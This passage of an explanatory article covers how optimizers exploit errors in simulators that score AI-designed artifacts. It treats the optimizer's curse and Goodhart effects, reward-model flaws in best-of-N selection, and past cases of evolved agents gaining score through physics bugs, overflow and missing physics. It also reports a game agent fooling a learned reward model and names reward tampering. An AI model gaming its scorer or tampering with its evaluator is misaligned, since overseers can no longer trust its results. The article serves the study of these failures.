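# Simulators as judges of AI-designed artifacts, and how optimizers exploit their errors

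## What does it mean to let a simulator judge a design?

A simulator is a computer program that predicts how a design would behave once built. Some simulators solve physical equations, others apply formulas fitted to measurements, and others are neural networks. Engineers have used simulators for decades to check bridges, wings and circuits before paying for a prototype. AI systems now produce designs too, such as antennas, drug molecules and robot controllers. These systems often use a simulator's output as the score for comparing designs, and they change a design to raise that score.

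An optimizer is any process that searches for high-scoring designs. Examples include evolutionary algorithms, which mutate designs and keep the better ones; gradient methods, which follow the slope of the score; reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error with a numerical reward; and agents that run on language models.

### From drawing to score

Suppose an L-shaped steel bracket holds a pump on a wall. One arm lies flat against the wall, and the other sticks out 100 mm and carries the weight. The maker wants a bracket of at most 400 grams that carries as much as possible before the steel yields, or bends permanently. A finite-element program judges the design. According to *MechFoundry* (2026), a paper on agents that analyze everyday objects, such a program needs a geometry, a mesh, supports and loads, and a material model. Given these, it computes the bracket's response without human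 involvement.

The geometry is a computer drawing with arms 40 mm wide and 6 mm thick. The mesh divides that drawing into many thousands of small blocks, usually tetrahedra, whose corners are the nodes. The unknowns are the movements of every node in three directions, and the program uses a simple rule to interpolate the movement inside each block from its corners. The material model gives the stress that a given amount of stretching produces. The supports hold the nodes around the bolt holes still, and the load pushes down on the free arm with 500 newtons, the weight of about 50 kg. Forces must balance at every node, which gives a large set of linear equations, $Ku = f$, where $f$ is the applied forces, $u$ is the unknown movements, and $K$ is the stiffness that follows from the mesh and the material. The program solves for $u$, calculates the stresses from it, and reports the highest one.

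Suppose that figure is 208 megapascals, and the steel yields at 250. Stress in this model is proportional to load, so the bracket should hold 500 × 250/208, or about 600 newtons. This is its simulated score, the number the optimizer tries to raise. The optimizer removes some steel from the tip of the arm, where stress is low, and adds a rib across the corner. The program meshes and solves again, the score rises to 700, and the optimizer keeps the change. After several hundred rounds, the score is 900 newtons and the maker has the bracket built.

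A design's real performance is the same quantity measured on a test rig. Its simulation error is the simulated score minus the real performance. If the first bracket scores 600 newtons in simulation but yields at 560 newtons on the rig, its simulation error is 40 newtons. Roboticists often speak of a sim-to-real gap, the difference between how designs or controllers perform in simulation and in the world.

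Much of this loop already runs without people. In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, Wilke (2026) gave a team of language-model agents one photograph of a steel L-bracket. In 22 minutes and for about a dollar, the agents built a mesh of 171,504 nodes, ran seven finite-element analyses, found that the bracket would fail and proposed a redesign. Three of the seven runs tried different guesses about how the bracket was held, and the other four varied the load, the material and the mesh. A photograph does not determine any of these. Wilke says a professional engineer must still review and sign off on any such analysis.

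Agents usually see only a summary of the solver's results. In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026), a controller outside the agent runs the analysis and returns a short report of failed requirements and measured margins. The agent then revises its drawing program and submits again. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) sets 26 engineering tasks, most of them in optics, and lets agents test candidate designs a limited number of times before a final grading. The strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, used about 25 tests per task. It produced valid designs on all 16 open-ended tasks, but only two met the performance targets. The final grade also comes from simulation, since the evaluator rebuilds the submitted design in software and recomputes its performance. If the tests and the final grading share the same physics, neither will reveal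 a mistake in it. Catching the mistake requires a held-out judge, which is a second simulator or a physical test that never gave the optimizer feedback.

### Where simulation error comes from

The bracket's 40 newtons could have come from a coding bug. A line of code that drops part of the load whenever the mesh changes would make every bracket look stronger than it is. Coding mistakes are common in scientific software. *A comprehensive high-order solver verification methodology for free fluid flows* (2017) quotes an older survey that found about 8 serious faults per 1,000 lines of code in C and about 12 in Fortran.

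The code can also be right but the mesh too coarse. Stress rises steeply near the bracket's inner corner, and a mesh of large blocks smooths out the peak. If a finer mesh gives 220 megapascals where the coarse one gave 208, the predicted strength drops from 600 newtons to 568. This is numerical error, the part of simulation error that comes from solving the equations approximately, on a finite mesh or with finite time steps.

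Wrong parameters make a simulator's result wrong even when it solves its equations perfectly. If the steel in the workshop yields at 235 megapascals instead of the assumed 250, the bracket holds about 565 newtons. The tightness of the bolts and the exact position of the pump are also parameters that can be wrong.

Finally, model-form error comes from equations that leave out or misstate some physics. The bracket program assumes that the bracket keeps its shape and that stress is proportional to load. But a thin rib under compression can buckle sideways long before its steel yields. Refining the mesh will not reveal this, because the equations leave out buckling.

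*Verification and Validation* (2021), a paper on simulating turbulent flow, divides error in much the same way. Bugs aside, it lists input or parameter error, numerical error, and modeling error, which it defines as the difference between the exact solution of the mathematical model and physical truth. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) describes the same division in its field. But *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters* (2021), which deals with nuclear reactor codes, counts numerical error as part of model uncertainty because the two are generally hard to separate.

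That survey adds a source of error that matters a good deal for AI, the surrogate that often replaces a slow simulator. A surrogate is a fast approximate model, often a neural network, that imitates a simulator or an experiment. Its errors add to those of the original, and the only way to avoid them is to use the original. In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) trace the surrogate's errors to two causes: the training data are finite and perhaps noisy, and training may not find the best solution.

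Errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the coarse mesh overstates the bracket's strength by 30 newtons and a cautious figure for the steel understates it by 30, the program will match the test rig exactly for this bracket. Sharpening the corner increases the mesh error but leaves the steel error about the same, so the program and the rig no longer agree. Calibration can produce such agreement because it adjusts parameters until the output matches measurements. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a remedy from the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan, who added a separate term for model discrepancy, the systematic difference between the model's best possible output and the real system. Without that term, the fitted parameters may compensate for missing physics and look better known than they are.

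Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that the simulator solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks by experiment that the equations describe the real system well enough for a stated use. The validated domain is the range of designs and conditions for which someone has compared the simulator with experiment.

### An accurate score for the wrong thing

A simulator can be free of all these errors and still reward a useless bracket. The score measures only the downward load at which the steel yields. An optimizer could raise it by running the rib right in front of the bolt holes, where it would keep a wrench from reaching the bolts. If testers made a special effort to bolt this bracket to the test rig, it would hold 900 newtons as predicted, so the simulation error would be zero, but nobody could mount it on a wall. Better steel data and a finer mesh wouldn't fix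 this, because the fault is in what the maker asked for.

To tell a flawed simulator from a badly chosen score, engineers can build the design and measure the quantity that the simulator scored. If the measurement falls short of the simulated value, the simulator is wrong. If the two agree and the design is still bad, the score omitted something that matters. This test requires a precise definition of the quantity. Suppose the bracket twists when people lean on the pump from the side. If the score was "downward load at yield", it was incomplete, but if it was "load the bracket will bear in use", the simulator had the wrong inputs.

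Two old game-playing agents show the same contrast. Jan Leike, then head of DeepMind's agent alignment team, described both in a Future of Life Institute interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). OpenAI had trained an agent to race a boat by rewarding it for points. The agent never finished the race and instead circled in a lagoon where the buoys that gave points kept reappearing. The game counted those points correctly. In the Atari game Hero, a player earns points by shooting spiders, and there the agent's reward came from a learned model of human feedback. The agent repeatedly stood next to a spider, fired and turned away so that the shot missed, and the model rewarded each miss as a hit. Only the Hero agent's trick corresponds to exploitation of a simulator, which means gaining simulated score through simulation error instead of real performance,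 with or without intent.

The literature on AI safety often groups reward gaming with reward tampering. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses "reward gaming" for any case in which an agent benefits from a reward function that wrongly gives high reward to undesired behavior, and "reward tampering" for cases in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. Software barriers help against tampering. For example, Momeni and colleagues run the evaluator in a separate container that agents can neither inspect nor modify. Such a barrier does not correct errors in the evaluator's physics.

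### Designs that people cannot assess

Someone who has worked with brackets can look at one and guess roughly whether it will hold. But one design space in the tasks of Momeni and colleagues has 6,000 sites, each with or without a tiny hole, which allows more than $10^{1800}$ patterns, and an expert can't tell which of two patterns performs better by looking at them. A physical test would show which is better, but every test requires making the device, and an optimizer may need hundreds of evaluations in an afternoon. A simulator can provide them with little time or expense. It can also repeat any evaluation under the same conditions, which reveals small improvements that would be lost in the scatter of real measurements.

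Work that people cannot assess is also a central problem in AI oversight, and Leike and colleagues made one of the main proposals for handling it in 2018. They start from reward modeling, in which a person gives feedback on what an agent does, a model learns to predict that feedback, and the predictions serve as the agent's reward. This assumes that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. But an unaided person can't evaluate some outcomes, such as machine code or a folded protein. They therefore propose recursive reward modeling, in which a first agent learns a narrow task from direct human feedback and then helps the person evaluate a second agent on a harder task. The second agent helps with a third, and so on.

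The paper illustrates this with a fantasy novel, where helpers summarize the plot and check the prose, and with a research paper, where a helper reviews the experiments. Leike added an engineering case in the 2019 interview. An agent produces a plan for a computer chip that is too complicated for even an expert in chip design to follow. The expert still knows what matters in a chip, such as its speed and thermal properties. For each property, a helper agent writes a report or produces a benchmark result, and the expert combines these into feedback for the agent that designed the chip. Leike said the recursive part was only an idea at that time.

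A helper that reports the temperature of a chip nobody has made must predict it, and for most hardware that means running a simulator. The helper's report is then no more accurate than the simulator. Leike and colleagues say it is an open question whether small mistakes by one agent lead to larger ones in the agent it helps to train, or whether the training dampens them. They also warn that if the person forgets to evaluate some aspect of the outcome, the new agent might optimize that aspect in an arbitrary direction, as in the example of the bracket and the wrench.

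Rohin Shah, who reviewed the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, was less optimistic about its approach because it needs tasks with quick outcomes. An agent that teaches mathematics to children, for example, produces nothing to evaluate for days or months. Hardware has a similar delay. Simulation removes the delay but replaces the actual outcome with a prediction.

### Accuracy on the designs that win

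Jakeman and colleagues observe that a model used for design needs accurate predictions only along the optimizer's trajectory, the series of designs that the search passes through. But nobody knows the trajectory in advance, and it depends on the score, including any errors in it.

Suppose 1,000 candidate brackets have real strengths between 400 and 700 newtons. A simulator estimates the strength of 990 of them to within 5 percent. The other ten have thin ribs that buckle, and the simulator overestimates their strength by a factor of two. An engineer who tests twenty brackets at random has an 82 percent chance of missing all ten, and could then reasonably report that the simulator is accurate to within 5 percent. But an optimizer that picks the highest-scoring bracket will always pick one of the ten, because each of them scores at least 800 newtons and none of the others can score above 735.

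So a simulator that is accurate on ordinary designs may be inaccurate on the ones an optimizer selects. Even if the errors in its scores were random, the design with the best score would tend to turn out worse than estimated, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse. The error on thin ribs is worse than random error because the program makes it every time, and the search can learn to produce more of them. Testing more brackets helps only if they include ones like those the optimizer selects. Jakeman and colleagues note that validation data are usually scarce and may not represent the model's intended use, which is often to predict cases where no experiment exists. A maker's test records come from brackets drawn by people, who seldom make ribs that thin.

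## Why does the design with the best simulated score tend to disappoint?

Suppose three brackets would each yield at exactly 600 newtons on the test rig. A simulator scores them with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 20 newtons, so each score is an unbiased estimate of its bracket's strength. But the maker builds the bracket with the highest score, which averages 617 newtons, and that bracket still yields at 600. With ten such brackets, the highest score averages 631.

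Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They wrote about decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several projects and a manager picks the one with the highest estimate. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives examples. In the 1969 lease sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled \$900 million and the second-highest bids only \$370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth \$8.00, the average winning bid was \$10.01.

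A simulator usually gives the same design the same score every time, so its errors aren't random in the way measurement noise is. They count as random here only because nobody knows in advance which designs will score too high. The 2026 post *The best cause will disappoint you*, which applies the curse to rankings of charities, notes that wrong assumptions, bad guesses and mathematical mistakes produce it just as noise does.

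### Why fair estimates give a biased winner

Let $R_i$ be the real performance of design $i$ and $S_i$ its simulated score. The scores are unbiased, which means that for every design the average of $S_i$ over the possible errors equals $R_i$. Write $w$ for the design with the highest score and $b$ for the design that is really best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives the proof as two inequalities:

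$$S_w - R_w \;\ge\; S_w - R_b \;\ge\; S_b - R_b$$

The left inequality holds because $b$ is really the best design, so $R_b \ge R_w$. The right one holds because $w$ has the highest score, so $S_w \ge S_b$. Together they mean that the winner's simulation error is never smaller than the error on $b$. Which design is really best doesn't depend on the scores, so the error on $b$ averages zero. The winner's error therefore averages at least zero, and exactly zero only if no other design ever outscores $b$.

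The proof does not require the errors to be normal, independent or equal in size. It works because unbiasedness describes a score before anyone selects on it. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, make the same point about science, where researchers who report only statistically significant results overestimate the effects they report.

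The bias is smaller when the designs differ in true value, because the best one then wins more often. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were spaced one standard deviation of the estimation error apart. The best option won 73 percent of the time, and the winner's estimate was too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.85 when all three were equal. The 0.54 figure comes from *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original paper gave 0.22 because of an error in the simulation.

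The maker expects too much of the winner and may also have passed over a better design. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies how to choose among treatments after a randomized experiment, shows that the best correction depends on which of these two losses matters more to the person deciding.

### How the gap grows with the number of designs

Suppose an optimizer draws designs from a large pool. Their real performance, measured relative to the pool's average, follows a normal distribution with variance $s^2$. The simulator adds an independent normal error with mean zero and variance $e^2$, so the scores have variance $s^2 + e^2$.

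Let $m(n)$ be the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The best of $n$ designs has an expected score of

$$m(n)\,\sqrt{s^2+e^2}.$$

To find how much of this is real, take any design whose score is $S$. Its expected real performance is a fixed share of that score, namely the share of the variance that comes from real differences:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S] = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,S.$$

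Multiplying the winner's expected score by this share gives its expected real performance,

$$\frac{m(n)\,s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

The rest of the score, $m(n)\,e^2/\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$, is simulation error. If all designs are equally good, $s$ is zero and the error is $m(n)\,e$, as with the identical brackets.

The function $m(n)$ grows very slowly. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates it as $(0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4$ for any $n$ from 2 to 100 million. The following table takes $s = e = 1$, so real differences and errors are equally large.

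| Designs scored | $m(n)$ | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected real performance | Winner's expected simulation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 6.87 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

Scoring a million designs instead of ten more than triples the winner's simulation error, but it also more than triples the winner's real performance. Scoring more designs therefore still helps a maker who only wants a good bracket. If the maker promises a customer the winner's simulated score of 6.87 units, however, the bracket will deliver only about half of that.

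A better simulator reduces $e$ and therefore the gap, but ordinary signs of quality do not guarantee a fair estimate of the winner. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies decision rules, such as rules for matching refugees to places, that an optimizer fits to a model and an analyst then evaluates with a model. It shows that large false benefits can appear even if the model is accurate and well specified, the data come from random assignment, and the analyst splits the sample.

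### A bug in one design out of 100,000

The simulator could also have a bug that raises the score of one design in 100,000 by 20 units without changing its real performance. This bug would add only 0.0002 units to the average error in the pool and raise the variance of the error from 1 to about 1.004, so no ordinary measure of accuracy would reveal it.

If the optimizer scores 1,000 designs, there is a 99 percent chance that none has the bug, and the figures in the table still apply. If it scores a million, about ten designs will have it. Those ten score around 20, while the best of the others scores about 7, so they take the top ten places. Good and bad designs are equally likely to have the bug, so the winner is in effect the best of ten random designs. It scores about 22, and its expected real performance is about 1.1 instead of 3.44.

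The decline starts well before a million designs. The winner's expected real performance peaks at about 2.5, when the optimizer scores roughly 7,000 designs, and drops to about 0.7 near 300,000. It then recovers slowly, as the optimizer chooses among many designs that all have the bug. Getting back to 3.44 would take about a hundred billion designs, the number needed for a million of them to have the bug.

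In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) derive a general form of this result for language models. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a question, a reward model (a network trained to predict their quality) scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. If a flaw affects only the top fraction $\delta$ of scores, it can change the average quality of the returned answer by at most $N\delta$ times the range of possible quality, so it has little effect until N approaches $1/\delta$. They conclude that an increase in quality up to some N is no evidence about larger values of N.

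If an engineer uses an optimizer to search 1,000 simulated brackets, builds the highest-scoring ones and finds them sound, the engineer has learned almost nothing about whether the highest-scoring brackets from a search of a million would be sound.

### Heavy-tailed error

The bug produces a fixed error of 20 units, but other faults can produce errors of any size. Their effect depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$.

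Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved two theorems about this case. They were studying language models trained on rewards learned from human feedback, but the mathematics concerns any score that is the sum of a true value and an error. They ask what happens to the average true value of the options that score above a threshold as that threshold rises without limit.

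In the first theorem, that average falls back to the average of the whole pool, so selecting a very high score is no better than picking at random. The theorem assumes that:

- the error is independent of real performance;
- real performance has a finite mean;
- the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, under which a large sum of two errors almost always comes from one huge error;
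- the tail of real performance is much lighter than the tail of the error. Precisely, for some $p > 1$, the probability that real performance exceeds $t$, multiplied by $t^p$, becomes negligible beside the probability that the error exceeds $t$.

In the second theorem, the average true value rises without limit. The theorem again assumes independence and a finite mean, and it also assumes that real performance has no upper bound. The error must have a light tail, meaning that as $t$ grows, errors above $t + 1$ become negligibly rare compared with errors above $t$. Normally distributed errors satisfy this condition.

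Whether a very high score is evidence of good real performance depends on how quickly larger errors become less likely. With a standard normal error, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times less likely than an error of 9. A design with a very high score therefore probably has both a large error and good real performance, because that combination is far more likely than an even larger error alone. But if the probability of an error exceeding $x$ falls as $1/x^3$, an error above 100 is only 3 percent less likely than one above 99, so a very high score hardly depends on whether the design is good.

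The bug's error is not strictly heavy-tailed, because it is limited to 20 units. This limit is why performance eventually recovers, but few makers will simulate the hundred billion brackets needed to reach that point. Kwa and colleagues face the same issue with language models, which have a finite number of possible inputs. They treat an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well.

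Gui and colleagues add an intermediate case, for quality that has an upper limit. If errors follow a Laplace distribution, whose tail falls exactly exponentially, real performance levels off between the average and the best possible. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, performance fell as predicted when errors had quite heavy tails. When the tails were heavy but less extreme, performance was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory implies that it must eventually drop.

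### When bad designs have the largest errors

Both theorems assume that errors are independent of real performance, which is often false. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample with light tails, in which real performance is standard normal. Designs whose real performance is between −1 and 1 get a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 2, and all other designs get no error. The simulator is therefore unbiased at every level of quality. Yet as the score threshold for selecting designs rises, the average real performance of those selected goes to zero, the average of the whole pool. This happens because a score of 10 is much more likely to come from a mediocre design with a large error than from a design that really performs at 10.

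If the worst designs have the largest spread of errors, selection can do worse than random choice. Gui and colleagues prove this for normal errors and confirm it in simulation. In one of the failing cases, the score still ranked 83 percent of candidate pairs correctly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case in which a heavy-tailed error tends to be largest where the true value is smallest. Raising the threshold then drives the true value to its minimum. The thin-ribbed brackets that buckle are a plausible engineering counterpart.

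*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when the trouble starts if there are two kinds of candidates, correct and wrong, each with normally distributed scores. If the correct ones have the higher mean $\mu_c$ but the wrong ones have the larger standard deviation $\sigma_w$, the best wrong score catches up with the best correct score at roughly $n^\star$ candidates, where

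$$\ln n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

If sound brackets score 2 units higher on average, with standard deviations of 1 for sound brackets and 1.5 for unsound ones, this gives about 3,000 brackets.

The measurements so far come from reward models for text. In 2024 Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, both now old, and found that their rewards looked mostly light-tailed. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of a task and a reward model and found few failures, all of them in code generation. But they used only 32 candidate answers per question, and by their own bound a test that small can't reveal a flaw that appears in one answer out of 10,000. Physics simulators may well be worse, because a solver that is accurate on most designs can give an absurd number for a broken mesh, with no limit on the error.

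### Shrinking the winner's score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the scores, the analyst writes down a prior, which is a distribution for how good the designs are likely to be, and a second distribution for the errors. Bayes' rule then turns each score into an expected real performance, and the maker chooses by that figure. In the normal case it pulls each score toward the prior mean $\mu$:

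$$\hat R = \mu + \alpha\,(S-\mu), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+(e/s)^2}.$$

With $s = e = 1$, $\alpha$ is one half. The best of a million designs scores 6.87, and shrinkage reduces this to 3.44, exactly its expected real performance. The correction doesn't depend on how many designs the optimizer tried, because it already gives the average real performance of designs with that score. Once we know a design's score, learning that it was the highest adds no information about the design.

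If all errors have the same spread, shrinkage preserves the ranking, so the maker builds the same design but with a more realistic forecast. If the spreads differ, the choice can change. Suppose a conventional bracket scores 3 with an error spread of 0.5, and an unusual one scores 4 with a spread of 2. If $s$ is 1 and $\mu$ is 0, their shrunken scores are 2.4 and 0.8, so the conventional bracket ranks first.

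*The best cause will disappoint you* includes a toy model in which speculative charities are as good as well-studied ones on average, but the errors in their estimates are four times as large. A donor who picks the charity with the highest estimate chooses a speculative one 93 percent of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative charities would save nearly twice as many lives.

All this depends on knowing the two distributions. After presenting the Bayesian solution in lecture notes, Ben-Haim asks where the analyst is supposed to get them. If the analyst overestimates how much the designs vary, some of the bias remains, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out. In the example above, assuming $s = 2$ when the true value is 1 reduces 6.87 only to about 5.5.

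Being wrong about the errors can be much worse. The winning design has the bug, and the same factor of one half only reduces its score from 22 to 11, which is ten times its real performance and still the highest score. An analyst who knew the bug's size and frequency could correct for it perfectly, using Bayes' rule to attribute any score near 20 to the bug and rank those designs far below the designs without it. But an analyst who knew that much would fix the bug instead. Testing random brackets is unlikely to reveal the bug, since the chance that even one of 30 has it is about 1 in 3,300.

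Shrinkage also works poorly when similar designs share an error. An error common to every design doesn't change the ranking, because it shifts all the scores equally. Smith and Winkler, in a passage that Ben-Haim reprints, conclude that positive correlation between errors reduces the expected disappointment. But designs in the same family, such as brackets with thin ribs, tend to share simulator errors that designs in other families don't have.

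Suppose 100 thin-ribbed brackets score 2 units above the rest on average, and the real averages of such families vary with a standard deviation of 1. If each bracket's score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, averaging would reduce the error to 0.1, and shrinkage would give an estimated lead of 1.98. If all 100 share a single error with the same standard deviation, averaging doesn't reduce it, and the right estimate of the lead is 1. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will treat the 100 scores as separate evidence and estimate a lead almost twice as large as it should be. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests checking the winner with a second, independent estimate. That removes the selection bias only if the second estimate doesn't repeat the first one's errors, which it would if both simulators left out buckling.

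### Picking from a list and climbing toward error

So far the optimizer has only picked from a list of designs that was fixed before scoring began. Docking programs work this way when they score every molecule in a very large library. A bug that affects one design in 100,000 on the list stays that rare whatever the scores are.

Most optimizers use the scores to decide what to try next, which can make a rare bug easy to find. Suppose a design consists of 50 yes-or-no choices, and the bug takes full effect only if 17 particular choices are all "yes". Only one in 131,072 random designs meets that condition. But suppose each of the 17 choices also adds a little false score by itself, just as making a rib slightly thinner makes its simulated score slightly too high. An optimizer can then flip the choices one at a time and keep every flip that raises the score. As long as the false gains outweigh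 any real losses, it will have all 17 in place after 50 trials. An evolutionary algorithm can also spread a bug that it found by luck, because the first design with the bug outscores all the others and becomes the parent of the next generation.

A gradient method has the same weakness even without a bug. The slope of the score is the slope of real performance plus the slope of the error. Near the truly best design, real performance is almost flat, so most of the score's slope comes from error. Suppose a design has one adjustable dimension $x$, with real performance $-x^2/2$ and simulation error $x$. The truly best design is at $x = 0$, but the score, $x - x^2/2$, is highest at $x = 1$, so an optimizer that starts at the best design will move away from it. Between the two points, the score rises by 0.5 because the error grows by 1 while real performance falls by 0.5. By contrast, under the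 normal model for a list, more selection always improved the real outcome on average. Roboticists have measured this kind of bias in controllers they trained in simulation.

Kwa and colleagues used both methods on one of their reward models. They first looked at the rewards of 16,000 texts sampled from a chat model. Because sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, they then ran a search that altered the text piece by piece to raise the reward. The chat model would produce the best text from this search with a probability of about 1 in $10^{582}$, far too rarely for sampling to find it. The damage was small in this case, since the text had a reward of 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary output. They note that a stronger search might find something worse.

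The formulas for choosing the best design from a list don't apply to a search that climbs toward higher scores. They treat the $n$ designs as independent draws from a fixed pool, but each new design in such a search depends on the earlier designs' scores, including the errors in them. In a few hundred simulations, an optimizer can reach designs that a random sample of a billion would not contain.

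## What have optimizers done with bugs in simulators?

In the early 1990s, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims used an evolutionary algorithm to breed virtual creatures in a physics simulator, scoring them on tasks such as swimming or jumping. Each creature had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that applied torques at the joints. Some of the highest-scoring creatures moved in ways that no real object could.

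*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects this case and many others from the researchers who ran the experiments. Together, the optimizers exploited coding mistakes, numerical error and model-form error. They were simple by today's standards, and many of the cases are decades old.

### Energy from the time step

Sims scored simulated swimming creatures on their speed. The simulator advanced time in small steps, and at first it used Euler's method, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step. This worked well for ordinary motion, but errors accumulated when parts moved fast. Creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors added energy that pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

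A weight on a frictionless spring shows where such energy comes from. Let $x$ be the weight's displacement, $v$ its velocity and $\omega$ its angular frequency, which is $2\pi$ times the number of swings per second. The spring accelerates the weight by $-\omega^2 x$. With a time step of $h$, Euler's method computes

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n.$$

The energy per unit of mass is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$. When we insert the new values, the cross terms cancel:

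$$E_{n+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(v_n - h\omega^2 x_n)^2 + \omega^2 (x_n + h v_n)^2\right] = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_n.$$

The simulated spring gains energy at every step, however small the step is, while the energy of a real spring of this kind would stay constant. If we plot $v$ against $\omega x$, the true motion is a circle, but each Euler step follows the tangent and so ends slightly outside it.

With a step of 0.01 seconds, a weight that swings once per second gains 48 percent in energy every second, while one that swings five times per second multiplies its energy by about 12,000. Fast twitching therefore gains far more false energy than slow paddling. The published version of Sims's system used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the step. After such exploits were patched, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

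The problem persisted with better software. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 with a commercial physics engine and a time step of 0.05 seconds. Some creatures evolved movements too violent for a step of that length, and numerical errors accumulated until their body parts flew apart. Taylor and Massey therefore stopped a creature's simulation if the engine issued too many warnings or a body part reached a very high velocity. A shorter step would have made the simulation more stable but slowed every evaluation. They found that newer engines also became unstable in some situations, and expected evolutionary algorithms to run into such weaknesses almost inevitably.

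### Faulty collisions

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a bug in the code that detected collisions and computed their effects. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the error threw it high into the air. Sims had to patch this as well.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of small cells and scored them on how well they moved. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, based on a rule of thumb that such robots were more stable. Robots with only a few cells evolved, and their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected this with an upward force, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

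A cell falling at 1 meter per second can sink 1 millimeter into the ground during a 1-millisecond time step, and 10 millimeters during a 10-millisecond step. If the simulator pushes the cell out like a compressed spring, the energy it supplies grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step can supply up to 100 times as much. A real cell would first lose that energy compressing the ground, but the simulated cell gains it without losing any, because the simulator skipped the moment when the ground should have slowed the cell down.

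Cheney's team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the time step was calculated. The original time step depended on the number of cells in the design, so the optimizer could control the accuracy of its own evaluation by changing that number. A finite-element program that used a coarser mesh for simpler-looking brackets would have the same weakness.

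The developers of NERO, a video game released in 2005, intended players to place walls so that evolving robots would learn to walk around them. Instead, the robots evolved a wiggling motion that carried them straight up the walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine.

### Overflow and missing physics

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for the equipment that stops aircraft when they land on a carrier. Each aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the braking pressure on the drums. A good score required a smooth stop with little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

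The simulator stored the force on the aircraft in a format with an upper limit, and numbers above that limit rolled over to zero. In the same way, a 16-bit counter holds values from 0 to 65,535, and adding one to 65,535 gives 0. When software braked the aircraft with enormous force, the simulator could therefore record a force of zero and score the braking as perfectly gentle. Comparing the recorded force with the aircraft's momentum would have revealed the mistake, because a moving aircraft can't stop without a force.

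William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages called buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms, but the model was missing some physics, and the algorithm minimized the energy by placing all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to prevent this. The next search found another result with very low energy, but it violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

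The Buckingham potential, a common formula for the energy of two atoms at a distance $r$, shows how a respectable model can have such a flaw:

$$E(r) = A e^{-Br} - \frac{C}{r^6}.$$

The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. The formula can be accurate at normal distances between atoms. But as $r$ approaches zero, the repulsion levels off at $A$ while the attraction grows without limit, so the energy falls toward minus infinity. Comparing the formula with measurements of real materials would not reveal this error, because real atoms never get that close.

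### Box surfing

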